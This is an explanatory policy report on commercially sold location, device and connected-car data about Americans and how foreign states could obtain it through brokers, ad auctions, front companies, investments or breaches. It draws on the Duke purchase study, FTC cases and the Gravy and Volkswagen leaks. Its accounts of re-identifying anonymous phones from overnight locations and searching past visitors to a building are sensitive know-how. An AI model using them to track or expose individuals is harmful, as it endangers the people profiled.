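# Commercially available data on Americans as an input to foreign AI intelligence and targeting

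## What data is for sale, and what is a pattern of life?

Location data is usually sold as a very long table. The essential parts of each row are an ID that stands for a phone, a pair of map coordinates and a time. An invented row might list device 4c1f9a… at 38.8719 north, 77.0563 west, at 7:52 on a Tuesday morning. Those coordinates fall on the Pentagon. A buyer can learn very little from this row alone, because thousands of people enter the building every morning and the phone could belong to any of them.

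A month of rows for the same number reveals far more. Sorted by time, they might show the phone at one house in northern Virginia on most nights, at the Pentagon on weekdays, at a clinic every other Thursday, and then at an air base in Germany for nine days. The table doesn't include names, but anyone can look up who lives at the house's address.

Companies legally collect billions of such records and sell them, largely for advertising and market research. Foreign governments can also get them, sometimes by posing as ordinary customers. The worry is that a hostile state could use the records to single out or attack Americans, and that artificial intelligence could let it do so to many people at once.

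### Commercially available information

US intelligence agencies call this kind of data commercially available information (CAI), meaning information that anyone, including a foreign government, can buy. ODNI (2022) gives the fullest official account of the term. Outside advisers wrote the report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies. It defines CAI as any information obtained through a commercial transaction, whether a single purchase, a subscription or a licence to search the seller's database. Free samples also count if the seller would normally charge for them.

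The panel treated CAI as a subset of publicly available information, the official category for anything that a member of the public can read, see, request or pay for. A record of someone's movements over a year is therefore in the same category as a newspaper, and the panel thought the reasons for this arrangement no longer applied. CAI also includes much harmless material, such as a subscription to Jane's, the defence reference publisher. The problem is the data that describes people and their devices.

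ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* defines CAI more broadly, including data that companies supply only to governments. The framework replaced a May 2024 version, and the U.S. Space Force (2026) still applies it to its own units. The panel knew of this broader definition but did not use it. The panel's narrower definition is better for assessing what a foreign state can obtain, because a company that sells a product only to the U.S. government is not offering it to China or Iran.

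Whether information counts as CAI depends partly on how the holder got it. The panel excluded stolen information sold on a black market. It also excluded what a government learns from spies or wiretaps, and what a phone company or bank hands over under a warrant or subpoena, because no sale takes place. A Chinese company that runs a popular app in the United States can also get data without a sale, by recording its users' locations itself. Fear of this helped produce the 2024 American law against TikTok's Chinese ownership.

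These distinctions matter for policy because a rule about sales doesn't stop a hacker and better network security doesn't stop a paying customer. They matter less to the person in the data, since the contents may be identical. A 2021 Duke University report that the panel quoted described two ways for a foreign service to get a data company's files. It could buy them legally through a front company, which is a purchase of CAI, or break in and copy them, which is not.

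### Data brokers and what they sell

The sellers are mostly data brokers, companies that collect or buy data about people they have no direct dealings with, and sell it. A company that buys a weather app's location records and resells them is a broker in this sense, though the app's maker is not, since its users chose to install the app. Most of the people in the broker's files have never heard of it. The panel borrowed a description from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which said that each source may give a broker only a few facts about a person, but the broker can put them together into a composite of that person's life.

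Justin Sherman, who runs the research firm Global Cyber Strategies and has written much of the recent policy commentary on the subject, counts thousands of such companies in the United States. His *Tackling Data Brokerage Threats to American National Security* (2024) traces the trade in location data mainly to app developers, telephone companies, and makers of internet-connected cars. Sherman also claims that location data on the market covers virtually everyone in the United States. That may be true of the whole market, but any single dataset covers far fewer people. The *New York Times* obtained one for a 2019 investigation that held more than 50 billion location points from the phones of about 12 million Americans, or roughly one in 27.

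Device identifiers are the second kind of data for sale, both within location tables and as separate products. A phone has several, and the most important in this market is the advertising ID, which the next part explains. Brokers also sell personal attributes. Sherman's lists include religion, marital status, party registration, income, debts, prescriptions and particular medical conditions. A foreign intelligence service that wants to know which officers at a base are short of money may learn more from financial data than from location data, and most from the two together.

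### The advertising ID, and why a table without names is not anonymous

An advertising ID is a resettable number that a phone gives to apps and advertisers so that advertisers can recognise the phone in different apps. Apple and Google assign these numbers to the phones that run their software, according to *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org. A data buyer can use the ID to join separate records to one device. For example, if a weather app reports a phone's position at breakfast and a game reports it at lunch, anyone who holds both reports can link them by the shared ID, even though neither developer knows about the other. The ID is also sent with the phone's other details into real-time bidding, the automated auctions that fill advertising slots.

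In its *Second Amended Complaint* against Kochava, an American data broker, the FTC alleges that the company attached an advertising ID to every pair of coordinates it sold, so a customer could follow a phone for a day, a month, or a year or more. According to the FTC, the places such a trail can reveal include addiction clinics and shelters for victims of domestic violence.

Re-identification means linking records that carry no name to a named person. One way to do this is to work from the movements themselves, since the place where a phone spends its nights is usually its owner's home. Kochava described this method in its own marketing material, which is quoted in the lawsuit and reported in MediaPost's *Kochava's Location Data 'Easily Linkable' To Individuals, FTC Charges*. The company took the phone's resting position between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and discarded known business addresses.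 Property records or a people-search site will then supply a name for the house. If several adults live there, the place where the phone spends its working day will often show which of them owns it.

The other way to identify a device's owner is to buy data that links advertising IDs to names. The FTC alleged that Kochava held advertising IDs together with names, home addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, age, ethnicity and yearly income, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Court Unseals FTC Complaint Against Kochava Alleging Unfair Data Practices* (2023), a law firm's summary of the case. A customer with such a table can look up an ID from a location file and find the person's name.

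Resetting the number offers limited protection. It breaks the record on the day of the reset, but if a new number then appears every night at the same house and every morning at the same office, a buyer can guess that the two belong to the same person. Sherman therefore argues that nobody can make device-level location data truly anonymous and keep it useful, because the routines that make the data worth buying also identify the person. A seller can instead remove the device numbers and offer only hourly counts of the phones in a place, which largely protects individuals. Sherman objects that these counts are still enough for an attacker who wants to know when a building is nearly empty.

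ODNI policy requires intelligence agencies to treat an American's phone location over an extended period as personally identifiable information whenever other available data could tie the phone to its owner.

### Pattern of life

A pattern of life is the set of regular places, times and contacts of a person or group, inferred from repeated observation. The military used the phrase well before there was much of a market in phone locations. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008), a paper on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, describes how American special operations forces built such patterns in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2004 and 2007. Their enemies hid among civilians, so a single sighting was of little use. Aircraft kept cameras on a suspect's house around the clock and followed the suspect's car, while analysts noted every place and person along the way. The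 links between these places and people revealed over time where a network met, stored weapons and moved money. The analysts also learned to recognise some suspects by how they walked or parked. Tracking the network around Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the al-Qaeda leader in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of this surveillance before an airstrike killed him.

The method was expensive, and the cameras had such a narrow view that they could not be used to search for a target. Operators needed a tip from an informant or an intercepted call to know where to look. Location data eases both limits. A location dataset already holds the past movements of every phone in it, so a buyer can draw a line around a building on a map, find the phones that were inside it last March, and trace each one home. Sherman calls attention to this kind of retrospective search.

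Commercial location data tracks a phone, which can sit in a locker while its owner is elsewhere. The trail has gaps wherever no app reported a position, and there is no video to show who got out of a car. Flynn and colleagues stressed that no single source was enough even for them, because an intercept could locate a phone without revealing who held it, and a camera could follow someone without identifying them. The same caution applies to location data that a government buys.

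Groups, like individuals, have patterns of life. The National Security Agency's *Limiting Location Data Exposure* (2026) warned that location data can reveal the number of people at a site, the movement of supplies and an organisation's daily routine. An observer may learn something from a change in the time phones arrive at a base, even if every owner stays anonymous.

### Finding people and choosing targets

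A foreign state could use a pattern of life in two different ways. One is to find, profile or recruit people. American officials usually treat this as a matter of counterintelligence, which means protecting secrets and personnel from foreign spies. Here, "counterintelligence use" refers to what the foreign side does. A foreign intelligence service might look for phones that visit an intelligence agency's offices, identify their owners, and then search the owners' records for debts, an affair or other leverage. This work requires names, but the data need not be recent, since a visit to a brothel eight months ago can still be used for blackmail.

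Targeting here means choosing where and when to strike. A planner who wants to hit a barracks when it is fullest, or a convoy on its usual road, needs places and times but often not names. Old records may be enough for a building with a steady routine, while a unit that moves every few days requires nearly live data. Intelligence and targeting overlap in some cases, most obviously in an attempt to assassinate a particular official, which requires both a name and a timetable.

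Writers on the subject often blur the line between intelligence and attack, partly because they use the word "target" for both. Sherman's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, a commentary published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes intelligence services working from "pre-assembled targeting packages", meaning files on people, and lists physical attack separately. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, has acknowledged reports of an adversary using commercial location data "to target or surveil US personnel in theater" (quoted in Sherman 2026, *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*). This wording leaves open whether the adversary used the data to choose a strike or only to watch.

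### Why troops abroad are in American data

Commercially available data on Americans also covers Americans abroad. A soldier who deploys to Germany or the Gulf tends to take the same phone with the same apps, and its advertising ID does not change at the border. Reporters who examined more than three billion location points from an American broker found phones inside US bases in Germany. The supply chain can also be international. The reporters traced data of this kind to a Lithuanian marketing firm, which denies having been the source.

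Sellers do not always sort their records by country. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, told Congress in 2021 that the phone location data it received was global and that the vendor did not mark which points were American, so the agency had to separate them itself.

The Justice Department's 2025 rule on giving certain foreign countries access to Americans' data, known as the Data Security Program, uses the term "U.S. device". The Code of Federal Regulations' *U.S. device* (2025) defines this as any device that can hold or send data and that is, or could be, tied to a U.S. person. The device's location doesn't matter, so an American sergeant's phone at Ramstein Air Base in Germany qualifies just as it would in Ohio. The personal phone of a German electrician who works on the same base probably does not, although the two would look much alike in a broker's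 file.

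## How does a phone's location reach a broker, and how could a foreign state obtain it?

The hypothetical phone recorded at the Pentagon could have entered a broker's data by two main routes. Code inside one of its apps may have sent its position to a company that collects location data, or the app may have shared it with companies bidding to show an advertisement in the app. Either way, the owner had probably long before given a weather or parking app permission to use the phone's location.

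### Code inside the app

Most companies build their apps partly from software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code from other firms that draw maps, report crashes or show advertisements. *Developers beware ad libraries betray your users location privacy* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, examines the advertising SDKs. On Android, an SDK gets whatever location access the user has given the app, because the system has no separate permission for SDKs. A user who lets a speedometer app read the phone's location therefore gives the same access to every other company's code in the app. Android's precise setting locates the phone to within about 160 feet, and sometimes to within 10 feet. The approximate setting locates it only to within an area of about 1.2 square miles.

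Some SDKs come from location companies, which have paid app makers to include them. These SDKs send the phone's location directly to a firm that sells it. Advertising SDKs, which fill ad space, can also collect location. EFF read the public instructions for dozens of them and identified four, from InMobi, BidMachine, Verve and Huawei, that collect location by default whenever the app has permission. App makers have a reason to keep that setting on, since InMobi tells them that ad space with a location attached typically earns more.

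EFF also recorded the traffic from two Android apps that contain BidMachine's code, a QR-code scanner with more than 50 million downloads and a speedometer with more than 10 million. Both sent precise coordinates to BidMachine without showing the user any notice, although BidMachine's published guidance had ruled out precise collection. After EFF contacted it, the company corrected the guidance and replied that it cannot get a location unless the user has given the app permission, and that app makers are responsible for consent. Verve, by contrast, told EFF that it blurs positions to at least 1,850 feet, and its kit's public source code does round the coordinates. Two apps are too few to establish how common precise collection is, but the test shows that embedded code can send precise coordinates from a phone even when the app's developer has reason to think it does not.

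### The advertising auction

Advertising SDKs commonly feed real-time bidding auctions, which run while the screen is loading. The SDK gathers details about the phone and sends them to an ad exchange, the marketplace that runs the auction. The exchange puts them in a message called a bid request and sends it to many bidders at once. Most bidders are demand-side platforms, companies whose software buys ad space for brands. Each platform checks the request against any data it already holds on that phone, then bids or passes, and the winner's ad appears. Google, which dominates this business, allows less than a tenth of a second for an auction.

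The FTC's complaint against a data broker in Georgia, *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, listed the contents of a bid request: the advertising ID, the time, the name of the app or website, the maker of the phone and, if the user had location sharing on, precise coordinates. Together, these fields are enough to record where a phone was and when. A request can also include the phone's IP address, which identifies its internet connection and lets a recipient roughly locate the phone without any permission from the user.

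Two privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Enforce unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), examined Google's technical documents for their *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2025), which they filed with the FTC. They found that Google's requests may come with labels from data brokers, including one for payday and emergency loans. They also found a broker selling a segment that lets advertisers single out people on active duty or with a military address. Google scrambles the advertising ID but gives recipients instructions for unscrambling it. It also says that it makes the coordinates less exact, but not by how much. The groups put the volume at 31 billion transmissions a day about people in the United States, based on figures that Enforce obtained from Google in 2023.

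Only one bidder wins an ad auction, but every participant receives the data, according to EFF. FTC staff wrote that a request may go to dozens of bidders, and that few if any technical controls stop the losers from keeping the data. The exchanges rely on contract terms instead. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla broke those terms by storing the contents of auctions it had lost. The company estimated that about 60% of its data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from bidding exchanges. In 2019, it collected more than 273 million advertising IDs paired with a location. The remedies include a ban on keeping auction data for any purpose except taking part in auctions. FTC commissioners Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter described the case as the agency's first action over such data.

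Years earlier, a senior Google executive had asked in an internal discussion whether bidders were reselling the data. Colleagues concluded that it was hard to tell, because Google mostly sends data out and gets little back. The EPIC and ICCL Enforce complaint quotes the discussion.

### How resale hides the source

Mobilewalla supplemented its auction data with data bought from other brokers, and it sold raw location records to advertisers, analytics firms and other brokers. A single reading can therefore pass from an SDK to an exchange, a bidder, a broker and a second broker before anyone uses it. The final record may still name the app, as some of Mobilewalla's did, but none of the fields the FTC lists show which companies handled the reading.

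Location data can reach a broker without a reliable check that users agreed to share it. Some of Mobilewalla's suppliers drew on thousands of apps, but the FTC alleges that the company typically checked whether three to five of a supplier's apps told users about the sharing, and did so only once, before signing the contract.

App makers can also be unaware that a broker has their users' locations. In January 2025 a hacker took files from Gravy Analytics, an American location broker, including a list of thousands of apps such as Candy Crush and Tinder. Many of the developers told journalists that they had no relationship with Gravy, according to EFF. For 404 Media's *Candy Crush, Tinder, MyFitnessPal*, the security analyst Zach Edwards reviewed some of the data and concluded that Gravy appeared to be getting it from ad bidding, not from code in the apps. His conclusion is an inference from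 the files, but it is consistent with the developers' denials.

A long chain of sales helps a foreign intelligence service, because a broker can vet its own customer carefully and still not know who that customer sells to. Contracts often forbid resale, but Mobilewalla's conduct suggests that such clauses offer little protection when nobody can check compliance.

### Buying openly: the Duke study

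The best evidence on open purchase comes from a year-long Duke University experiment, reported in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested what brokers would sell about American troops and how closely they would check the buyer. The US Military Academy at West Point paid for the work.

The team used a program to search 533 websites of companies on the data broker registers of Vermont and California. It found 6,776 uses of the word "veteran" and more than 7,000 of "military" (the published study gives both 7,278 and 7,728). These figures count mentions rather than datasets, though some mentions advertised products such as a "Military Families Mailing List".

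The researchers then contacted 12 brokers, chosen from the search results and their own knowledge of the industry. They wrote from the domain datamarketresearch.org, with an internet address in Chicago. On calls they gave only first names and said, truthfully, that they were doing market research on consumer data and military personnel. Three brokers sold them data. The team then approached the same three, plus one location broker, from the domain dataanalytics.asia, with an internet address in Singapore. The original three sold to them again. The eight purchases came to 49,999 records and cost a little over $10,000. The study identifies the brokers only by number.

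| Buyer's domain | Seller | People covered | Price per record | Contents besides name, home address and email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .org | Broker 3 | 5,000 on active duty | $0.20 | Branch or agency |
| .org | Broker 3 | 5,000 friends and relatives of military personnel | $0.20 | None |
| .org | Broker 3 | 15,000 military personnel | $0.22 | Checkboxes for 15 health conditions |
| .org | Broker 4 | 5,000 on active duty | $0.125 | Mobile number |
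| .org | Broker 6 | 4,951 on active duty in Washington, Maryland and Virginia | $0.21 | Party, income, net worth, credit rating, religion, marital status |
| .asia | Broker 3 | 5,000 troops and veterans in Washington, Maryland and Virginia | $0.32 | Mobile number |
| .asia | Broker 4 | 5,000 troops and veterans | $0.12 | Mobile number, age, marital status, home value, interest in gambling |
| .asia | Broker 6 | 5,048 troops and veterans, with a focus on Fort Bragg, Fort AP Hill and Quantico | $0.25 | Net worth, credit rating, religion, ethnicity, ages and sexes of children |

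Larger orders cost much less. Broker 6's price list went down to one cent a person for 1.5 million records or more.

The brokers' checks on the buyer varied widely. Five of the 12 brokers, including all three that sold, had no verification beyond a payment form. Broker 4 first wanted to confirm the team's identity by phone, then dropped the requirement when the team changed its payment method. Two others objected that the customer was not a verified company or had no website. Broker 9, a location broker, would not supply records around military bases. Broker 6 refused to sell health data on members of the armed forces, but then sold data on their credit ratings and religion.

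The .asia address made only a small difference. Broker 4's representative complained that the broker could not vet the buyer and that the buyer had a .asia domain, but the broker held back only income and credit fields and sold the rest. Broker 3 offered the .asia buyer fewer fields than it had offered the .org buyer, and Broker 6 asked the .asia buyer no questions. The researchers could not tell whether the missing fields reflected a policy on foreign customers or just a different salesperson.

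The files contained many errors. Broker 6's file on the Washington area was 51% female, though women make up about 17% of the force. It was also 72% Republican, compared with 34% in survey data. Some of the broker's .asia records listed two children in one column and three in another. Broker 3's health file listed 11 supposed service members as having Alzheimer's disease and one as having all 15 conditions. Anyone who used these files to pick people to blackmail would run into a good many of these errors, but the wrong entries would cost them very little money.

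The study has several limits as evidence about foreign acquisition. The team bought no location data, for reasons of cost, availability and verification, so the purchases are not direct evidence about the phone at the Pentagon. It did talk to two location brokers. One, Broker 8, described an archive that came almost entirely from SDKs and covered the previous three years, except the last five days. That lag would rule out nearly live tracking. Broker 8 seemed open to tracking military personnel, then stopped replying. When the team approached it again as the .asia buyer, the broker required a confidentiality agreement, which the team would not sign.

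The researchers picked the 12 brokers by hand, so the quarter that sold is not an estimate for the whole industry. The .asia test went mainly to brokers that had already sold to an unverified stranger, so it could only show whether willing sellers became stricter. A diligent broker could also have worked out that it was dealing with American academics, because the buyer's website said the group belonged to Duke, the invoices gave a Duke address, and the wire transfers came through the university. However, the team saw no sign that any broker looked at the website.

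The study shows that three brokers sold named records of troops to a customer they had barely checked. I would not read it as showing that brokers knowingly sell to hostile states, and no foreign intelligence service appears in it as a buyer. When US Central Command acknowledged reports of an adversary using commercial location data, it did not explain how the adversary had obtained the data.

### Front companies and free samples

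The 2021 Duke report raised the possibility that a foreign buyer could use a front company, but this remains undocumented. Sherman and colleagues mention it again without giving an example. Sherman told The Record's *Data brokers are selling US service members' secrets, researchers find* that the experiment was "the floor" of what a foreign actor could do, because his team had a rule against deception and Russian intelligence does not. His point is fair, since the brokers that turned the researchers away wanted a website and a real company behind the order, and a front company would have both. Since the study, new US rules have barred many direct sales to buyers from China, Russia and the other countries of concern, which gives those buyers more reason to use a front company.

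Free samples are a better-documented source of this data. The reporters who found phones inside US bases in Germany got their data as a free sample from a broker that hoped to sell them a subscription. A foreign service posing as a customer could have requested the same sample, but no one has shown that one did.

### A place among the bidders

A company that joins the auctions as a bidder receives the data without buying it from a broker. Private surveillance firms have done this and sold the resulting tools. EPIC and ICCL Enforce cite Rayzone, an Israeli company that collected Google's bidding data for years. Its system could identify who had been in a particular building on a given day, going back several months. ICCL's *America's hidden security crisis* (2023) exposed a similar tool, Patternz, whose makers claimed to have profiles of five billion people.

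The evidence on Russian and Chinese bidders is weaker. *Is Google sharing data from Americans and Europeans with sanctioned Russian adtech*, a 2022 report by the advertising research firm Adalytics, examined a Google list of 307 companies eligible for bid requests under California's privacy law. About 19 were in China and 16 in Russia. One of the Russian firms, RuTarget, belongs to the state-controlled bank Sberbank and had been under US sanctions since that April. After the sanctions, Adalytics recorded several hundred cases of web browsers passing a Google user ID to RuTarget's servers, a routine step that lets two companies recognise the same person.

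Adalytics cautioned that eligible companies do not necessarily receive any data, that some on the list had gone out of business, and that RuTarget may have had no access to bid requests, or only to those from certain regions. EPIC and ICCL Enforce went further, writing in 2025 that Google had "provided data" to RuTarget. They also counted 2,365 companies that Google had certified, including a Tencent subsidiary and twelve firms with "Beijing" in their names, but that list includes analytics companies as well as bidders. The clearest confirmation that foreign firms receive such data came in 2021 from a different exchange, Magnite, which named several hundred foreign recipients in response to a question from six US senators. Google declined to name its own, citing confidentiality agreements.

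Google disputes the wider charge. In response to ICCL, it said that it had sent no bid requests to bidders in Russia since 2022 and does not share precise locations, according to MediaPost's *Privacy Watchdog Issues New Warnings About Real-Time Bidding*. EPIC and ICCL Enforce accept that Google may now send reduced requests to customers controlled by a foreign adversary, but object that these requests still include the exact time and identify the app. As of June 2025, the FTC had not confirmed that it was investigating their complaint, according to EPIC's *Yes, Your TV Is Probably Spying on You* (2025).

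A class action, *Jenkins v. Google LLC* (2026), has since accused Google of breaking the federal rule on bulk data. PPC Land's *Google sued over RTB data transfers to Baidu, ByteDance and Temu* lists the data at issue as web addresses, IP addresses, cookies and locations estimated from IP addresses. Those locations are far less precise than GPS. No court has yet tested these claims.

Even if a Chinese company receives the data, the Chinese state would still have to get it from the company. ICCL points to laws in Russia and China that let security agencies demand data from companies there, but those laws are not evidence that either government has made such a demand.

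### Investments and vendor contracts

A foreign state could also get the data by investing in a company that holds it, or through a contract to store, process or analyse it. The Data Security Program treats both arrangements as risks, so US officials clearly think them plausible, but the public evidence is mostly indirect. The closest example of the investment route is RuTarget, a company on Google's list of bidders, which the Russian state-controlled bank Sberbank bought in 2015. There is no sign that Sberbank bought it for intelligence purposes.

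Huawei's advertising SDK comes closest to a case of a foreign vendor collecting Americans' locations through apps. The Chinese company has claimed that more than 85,000 apps worldwide contain it. EFF found that the SDK adds the user's location to ad requests by default if the app has permission, and that Huawei's main integration guide does not mention how to switch this off. Huawei says in its privacy statement that it will not store precise locations. EFF relied on the SDK's documentation and did not publish a traffic test, and it is unclear from Huawei's figure how many of the apps are on American phones. The case does show that a company in a country of concern can receive locations directly, without a broker.

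### Breaking into a broker

A location broker's files can be stolen. Gravy Analytics reported in its *Notification of a Personal Data Breach to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority* (2025) that an intruder had taken some files from its Amazon cloud storage, apparently using a misappropriated access key. The company had learned of the intrusion from the intruder on 4 January 2025, and did not yet know how long it had lasted or whether the files held personal data.

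A hacker claimed in a Russian-language post on XSS, a forum popular with cybercriminals, to have breached the US location tracking company Gravy Analytics, according to Reuters' *Hacker claims breach of US location tracking company Gravy Analytics*. Alon Gal of the security firm Hudson Rock examined a sample of 10 million location records, heise online's *Apparent data leak at position data collector Gravy Analytics* reported. Each record had a phone ID, GPS coordinates, the app that supplied them and the type of phone. A list that circulated with the leak named 15,396 apps. Biometric Update's *Breach exposes privacy risk from de-anonymization of location data* reported more than 30 million location points, including some at the White House and on military bases. The full size of the theft is not public.

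Reuters described the hacker as unknown, and a Russian-language post on a criminal forum does not prove a link to the Russian state. But a foreign service could have benefited without carrying out the theft, since anyone watching the forum could have copied the sample.

A foreign state could also target a broker's customers, who hold copies of the same files and may guard them less carefully. Broker 6 sent the Duke team one of its military datasets as an ordinary email attachment.

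The Record cites the Chinese military's 2017 hack of Equifax, a credit reporting agency that also works as a data broker. The hackers took credit records, not phone locations, but the case is the firmest evidence on any of these routes that a foreign government has taken Americans' data from a broker.

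## What do cars and fitness trackers add?

The commuter whose phone appears at the Pentagon at 7:52 on a Tuesday may well have driven there, and a recent car keeps its own record of the trip. Most new cars have a built-in mobile connection for emergency calls, navigation, software updates and remote unlocking. The same connection sends data to the manufacturer. An owner who has denied every app access to location, or who left the phone at home, can still appear in the car's records.

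### What a connected car records and sends

The FTC's *Complaint* against General Motors gives the most detailed public account of what a car manufacturer collects. The agency alleges that since at least 2018 a program in millions of cars with OnStar, GM's emergency and navigation service, has sent GM the car's position every three seconds, starting when the driver turns on the ignition. Each record holds the latitude and longitude, elevation, heading, speed and time, plus a trip number that connects the points of one journey. Since 2019 the records have also carried an identifier linked to the Vehicle Identification Number (VIN), the car's permanent serial number. At one point GM let its data partner pass on which radio station the driver had chosen.

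A separate GM feature, Smart Driver, logged hard braking, rapid acceleration and speeds above 80 miles per hour.

Pixel Envy's *A Surveillance Contractor Is Marketing a Service for Locating Cars* quotes a report by Motherboard, Vice's technology site, on sensors inside car parts. These sensors can send the state of the airbags and seat belts, the engine temperature and the car's location to the carmaker or to third parties. Other companies then buy the data, repackage it and resell it.

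Cars also collect data about people other than the driver. When someone pairs a phone, the car may copy its contacts and call history to show who is calling. Parking and driver-assistance cameras film the street, and some manufacturers collect clips to improve their software. The sales and the leak described below involved the cars' locations, driving behaviour and owners' details, but no camera images.

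### How a car's trail differs from a phone's

A car's record lasts longer than a phone's because the VIN stays with the car until it is scrapped, even if the car changes owners. A phone's owner can reset its advertising ID in a few seconds.

The VIN also leads to a name more directly than a phone's location trail does. Anyone with only the phone's trail has to work out who lives at the house where the phone is kept overnight. Dealers, insurers, lenders and repair shops all keep files that match VINs to customers, so someone with a car's trail needs just one of those files to find a name. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* in the GM case, data linked to a VIN, or to the address where the car is kept, does not count as de-identified, even if GM has removed the owner's name.

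Cars also leave a denser location trail than phones. A phone location table has a point only where an app reported one. At one point every three seconds, a car driven an hour a day produces 1,200 points a day, or about 440,000 a year, which is consistent with the FTC's statement that GM collected hundreds of thousands of points on a single vehicle.

GM's contracts called for coordinates to six decimal places, a precision of about 4.5 inches on the ground. The true accuracy was probably worse, because a car's satellite receiver is commonly off by several feet or more. The records still showed one driver's car circling a hospital parking garage, and a month of another driver's records showed when that person left for work and came home.

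Car records stop at the parking space, so they can't show which office or clinic the driver walked into. They also don't show which member of a household was driving. A car usually stays at home when its owner deploys, so phone data is the better source on troops abroad. But a sergeant's car that stops moving for six months could suggest a deployment. And if a phone and a car make the same trip every morning, the name linked to the VIN is probably the phone user's as well.

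### How General Motors' data reached brokers and insurers

GM first ran the tracking program on a limited number of cars for its own purposes. By 2018, according to the FTC, GM's internal documents described the program's main purpose as making money from outsiders. GM expanded the program from around 500,000 vehicles to about nine million, as its contract with another company required.

From 2018, GM licensed the location stream to Wejo, a British company that dealt in connected-car data. Wejo could license it to other companies, which used it to plan roads, measure the audience for billboards and choose sites for shops. After Wejo filed for bankruptcy, the Texas consultancy Jacobs Engineering bought its assets on 3 January 2024 and signed its own licence with GM the same day. A foreign company therefore had legal access to the detailed movements of millions of American cars for several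 years. Britain is an ally, and GM approved every company that Wejo supplied, a stricter check than the FTC found at Mobilewalla. GM did not tell drivers who those companies were.

Insurers got their data separately. In December 2016 GM agreed to send Verisk, a company that compiles reports on people for insurers, the names, addresses and VINs of Smart Driver users along with their mileage, hard braking and speeding. LexisNexis Risk Solutions signed a similar contract in 2019, which added time stamps and seat belt use, according to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*. The resulting reports typically covered six months of driving events, and many drivers learned of the tracking only when an insurer raised their premium or dropped them. The fields the FTC lists for Verisk do not include coordinates, so the insurers' files were much less useful than Wejo's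 for following someone, but they did include names.

Many of these drivers had pressed a button marked "I Accept" at the dealership. The FTC objects that they could not have known what they were accepting. One button enrolled them in both Smart Driver and maintenance alerts. Anyone who tried to decline the basic OnStar terms saw a warning that they would lose services including automatic crash response. Some cars from model year 2019 or later had a setting that hid their location, but it was off by default.

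GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2026. For five years GM may not give drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, a legal category that includes Verisk and LexisNexis. For 20 years it must get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares such data, with exceptions such as emergencies. ArcaMax reported that GM was not fined. GM told The Record that it had already ended Smart Driver and its dealings with both companies.

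The order gives only partial protection against a foreign intelligence service. GM must ask past recipients to delete the data they hold, but it may resume sharing with a recipient that merely confirms it got the request. The order also covers only cars that individuals own, lease or use for personal purposes. It leaves out fleet cars, rental cars and vehicles GM sells or leases to government bodies such as the army.

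### The Volkswagen leak and the Ulysses offer

In December 2024 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left movement data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible to outsiders. According to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, Cariad had exposed a copy of an application's memory that contained the login details for Amazon cloud storage holding several terabytes of vehicle data.

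An anonymous source told the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, about the leak, and the club alerted Volkswagen on 26 November. The club also informed Germany's interior ministry and the state police, who gave Volkswagen and Cariad 30 days to fix the problem before it became public, according to Electrek's *Massive data leak at Volkswagen exposes 800000 EV drivers* (2024). Cariad responded within hours and fixed it.

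The data covered Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda cars and included the places where drivers had switched them on and off. TechSpot's *Volkswagen data leak exposes private information* gave the accuracy as ten centimetres for Volkswagen and Seat models but only ten kilometres for Audi and Skoda. The positions of about 460,000 cars were precise enough to reveal a driver's routine. The leak also exposed owners' contact details, according to DPA's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024). *Der Spiegel* found data on 35 electric cars of the Hamburg police, employees of Germany's federal intelligence services and people who drove to Ramstein Air Base, among others, according to Motor1's *VW Group location data exposed*.

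Cariad said that it collected the data to improve batteries and had never combined it into profiles of individuals. It had found no sign that anyone except the club had accessed the data, although its analysis was not finished. The data was not sold, and there is no evidence that a foreign service copied it. But a foreign service that found the login details first could have looked up which cars regularly parked outside an American base and, in some cases, who owned them.

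The Ulysses Group, a surveillance contractor that had previously sold services to the US military, also advertised car locations in bulk. A document that Motherboard obtained in 2021 offered access to more than 15 billion vehicle locations a month, in nearly every country except North Korea and Cuba, according to Techdirt's *Data Broker Looking To Sell Real-Time Vehicle Location Data To Government Agencies*. Ulysses told Motherboard that it had not sold the product to the US government, according to Slashdot's *Surveillance Company Wants To Sell Over 15 Billion Car Locations*.

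The 15 billion figure comes from a sales pitch and may be inflated. The pitch's promise of positions in near real time is more important. The archive that a location broker described to the Duke researchers ran five days behind. A service like the one Ulysses advertised would remove that lag for any vehicle it covered.

### The connected-vehicle rule

The main US security measure on cars is a rule about who makes them and their software, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 14 January 2025. From model year 2027, manufacturers owned by, controlled by or answerable to China or Russia may not sell connected cars in the United States, and no one may import or sell cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from such companies. A ban on importing these companies' connectivity hardware, the parts that link a car to outside networks, follows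 in model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts that have no model year. The rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which excludes heavy trucks and buses.

The software ban began to apply on 17 March 2026. Chinese or Russian software from before that date is exempt as long as no company under either country's control maintains or alters it afterwards, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). The manufacturer of a car whose software has a foreign link must file a declaration at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year, certifying that none of the software comes from Chinese or Russian suppliers. A company that can't certify this may apply for a specific authorisation.

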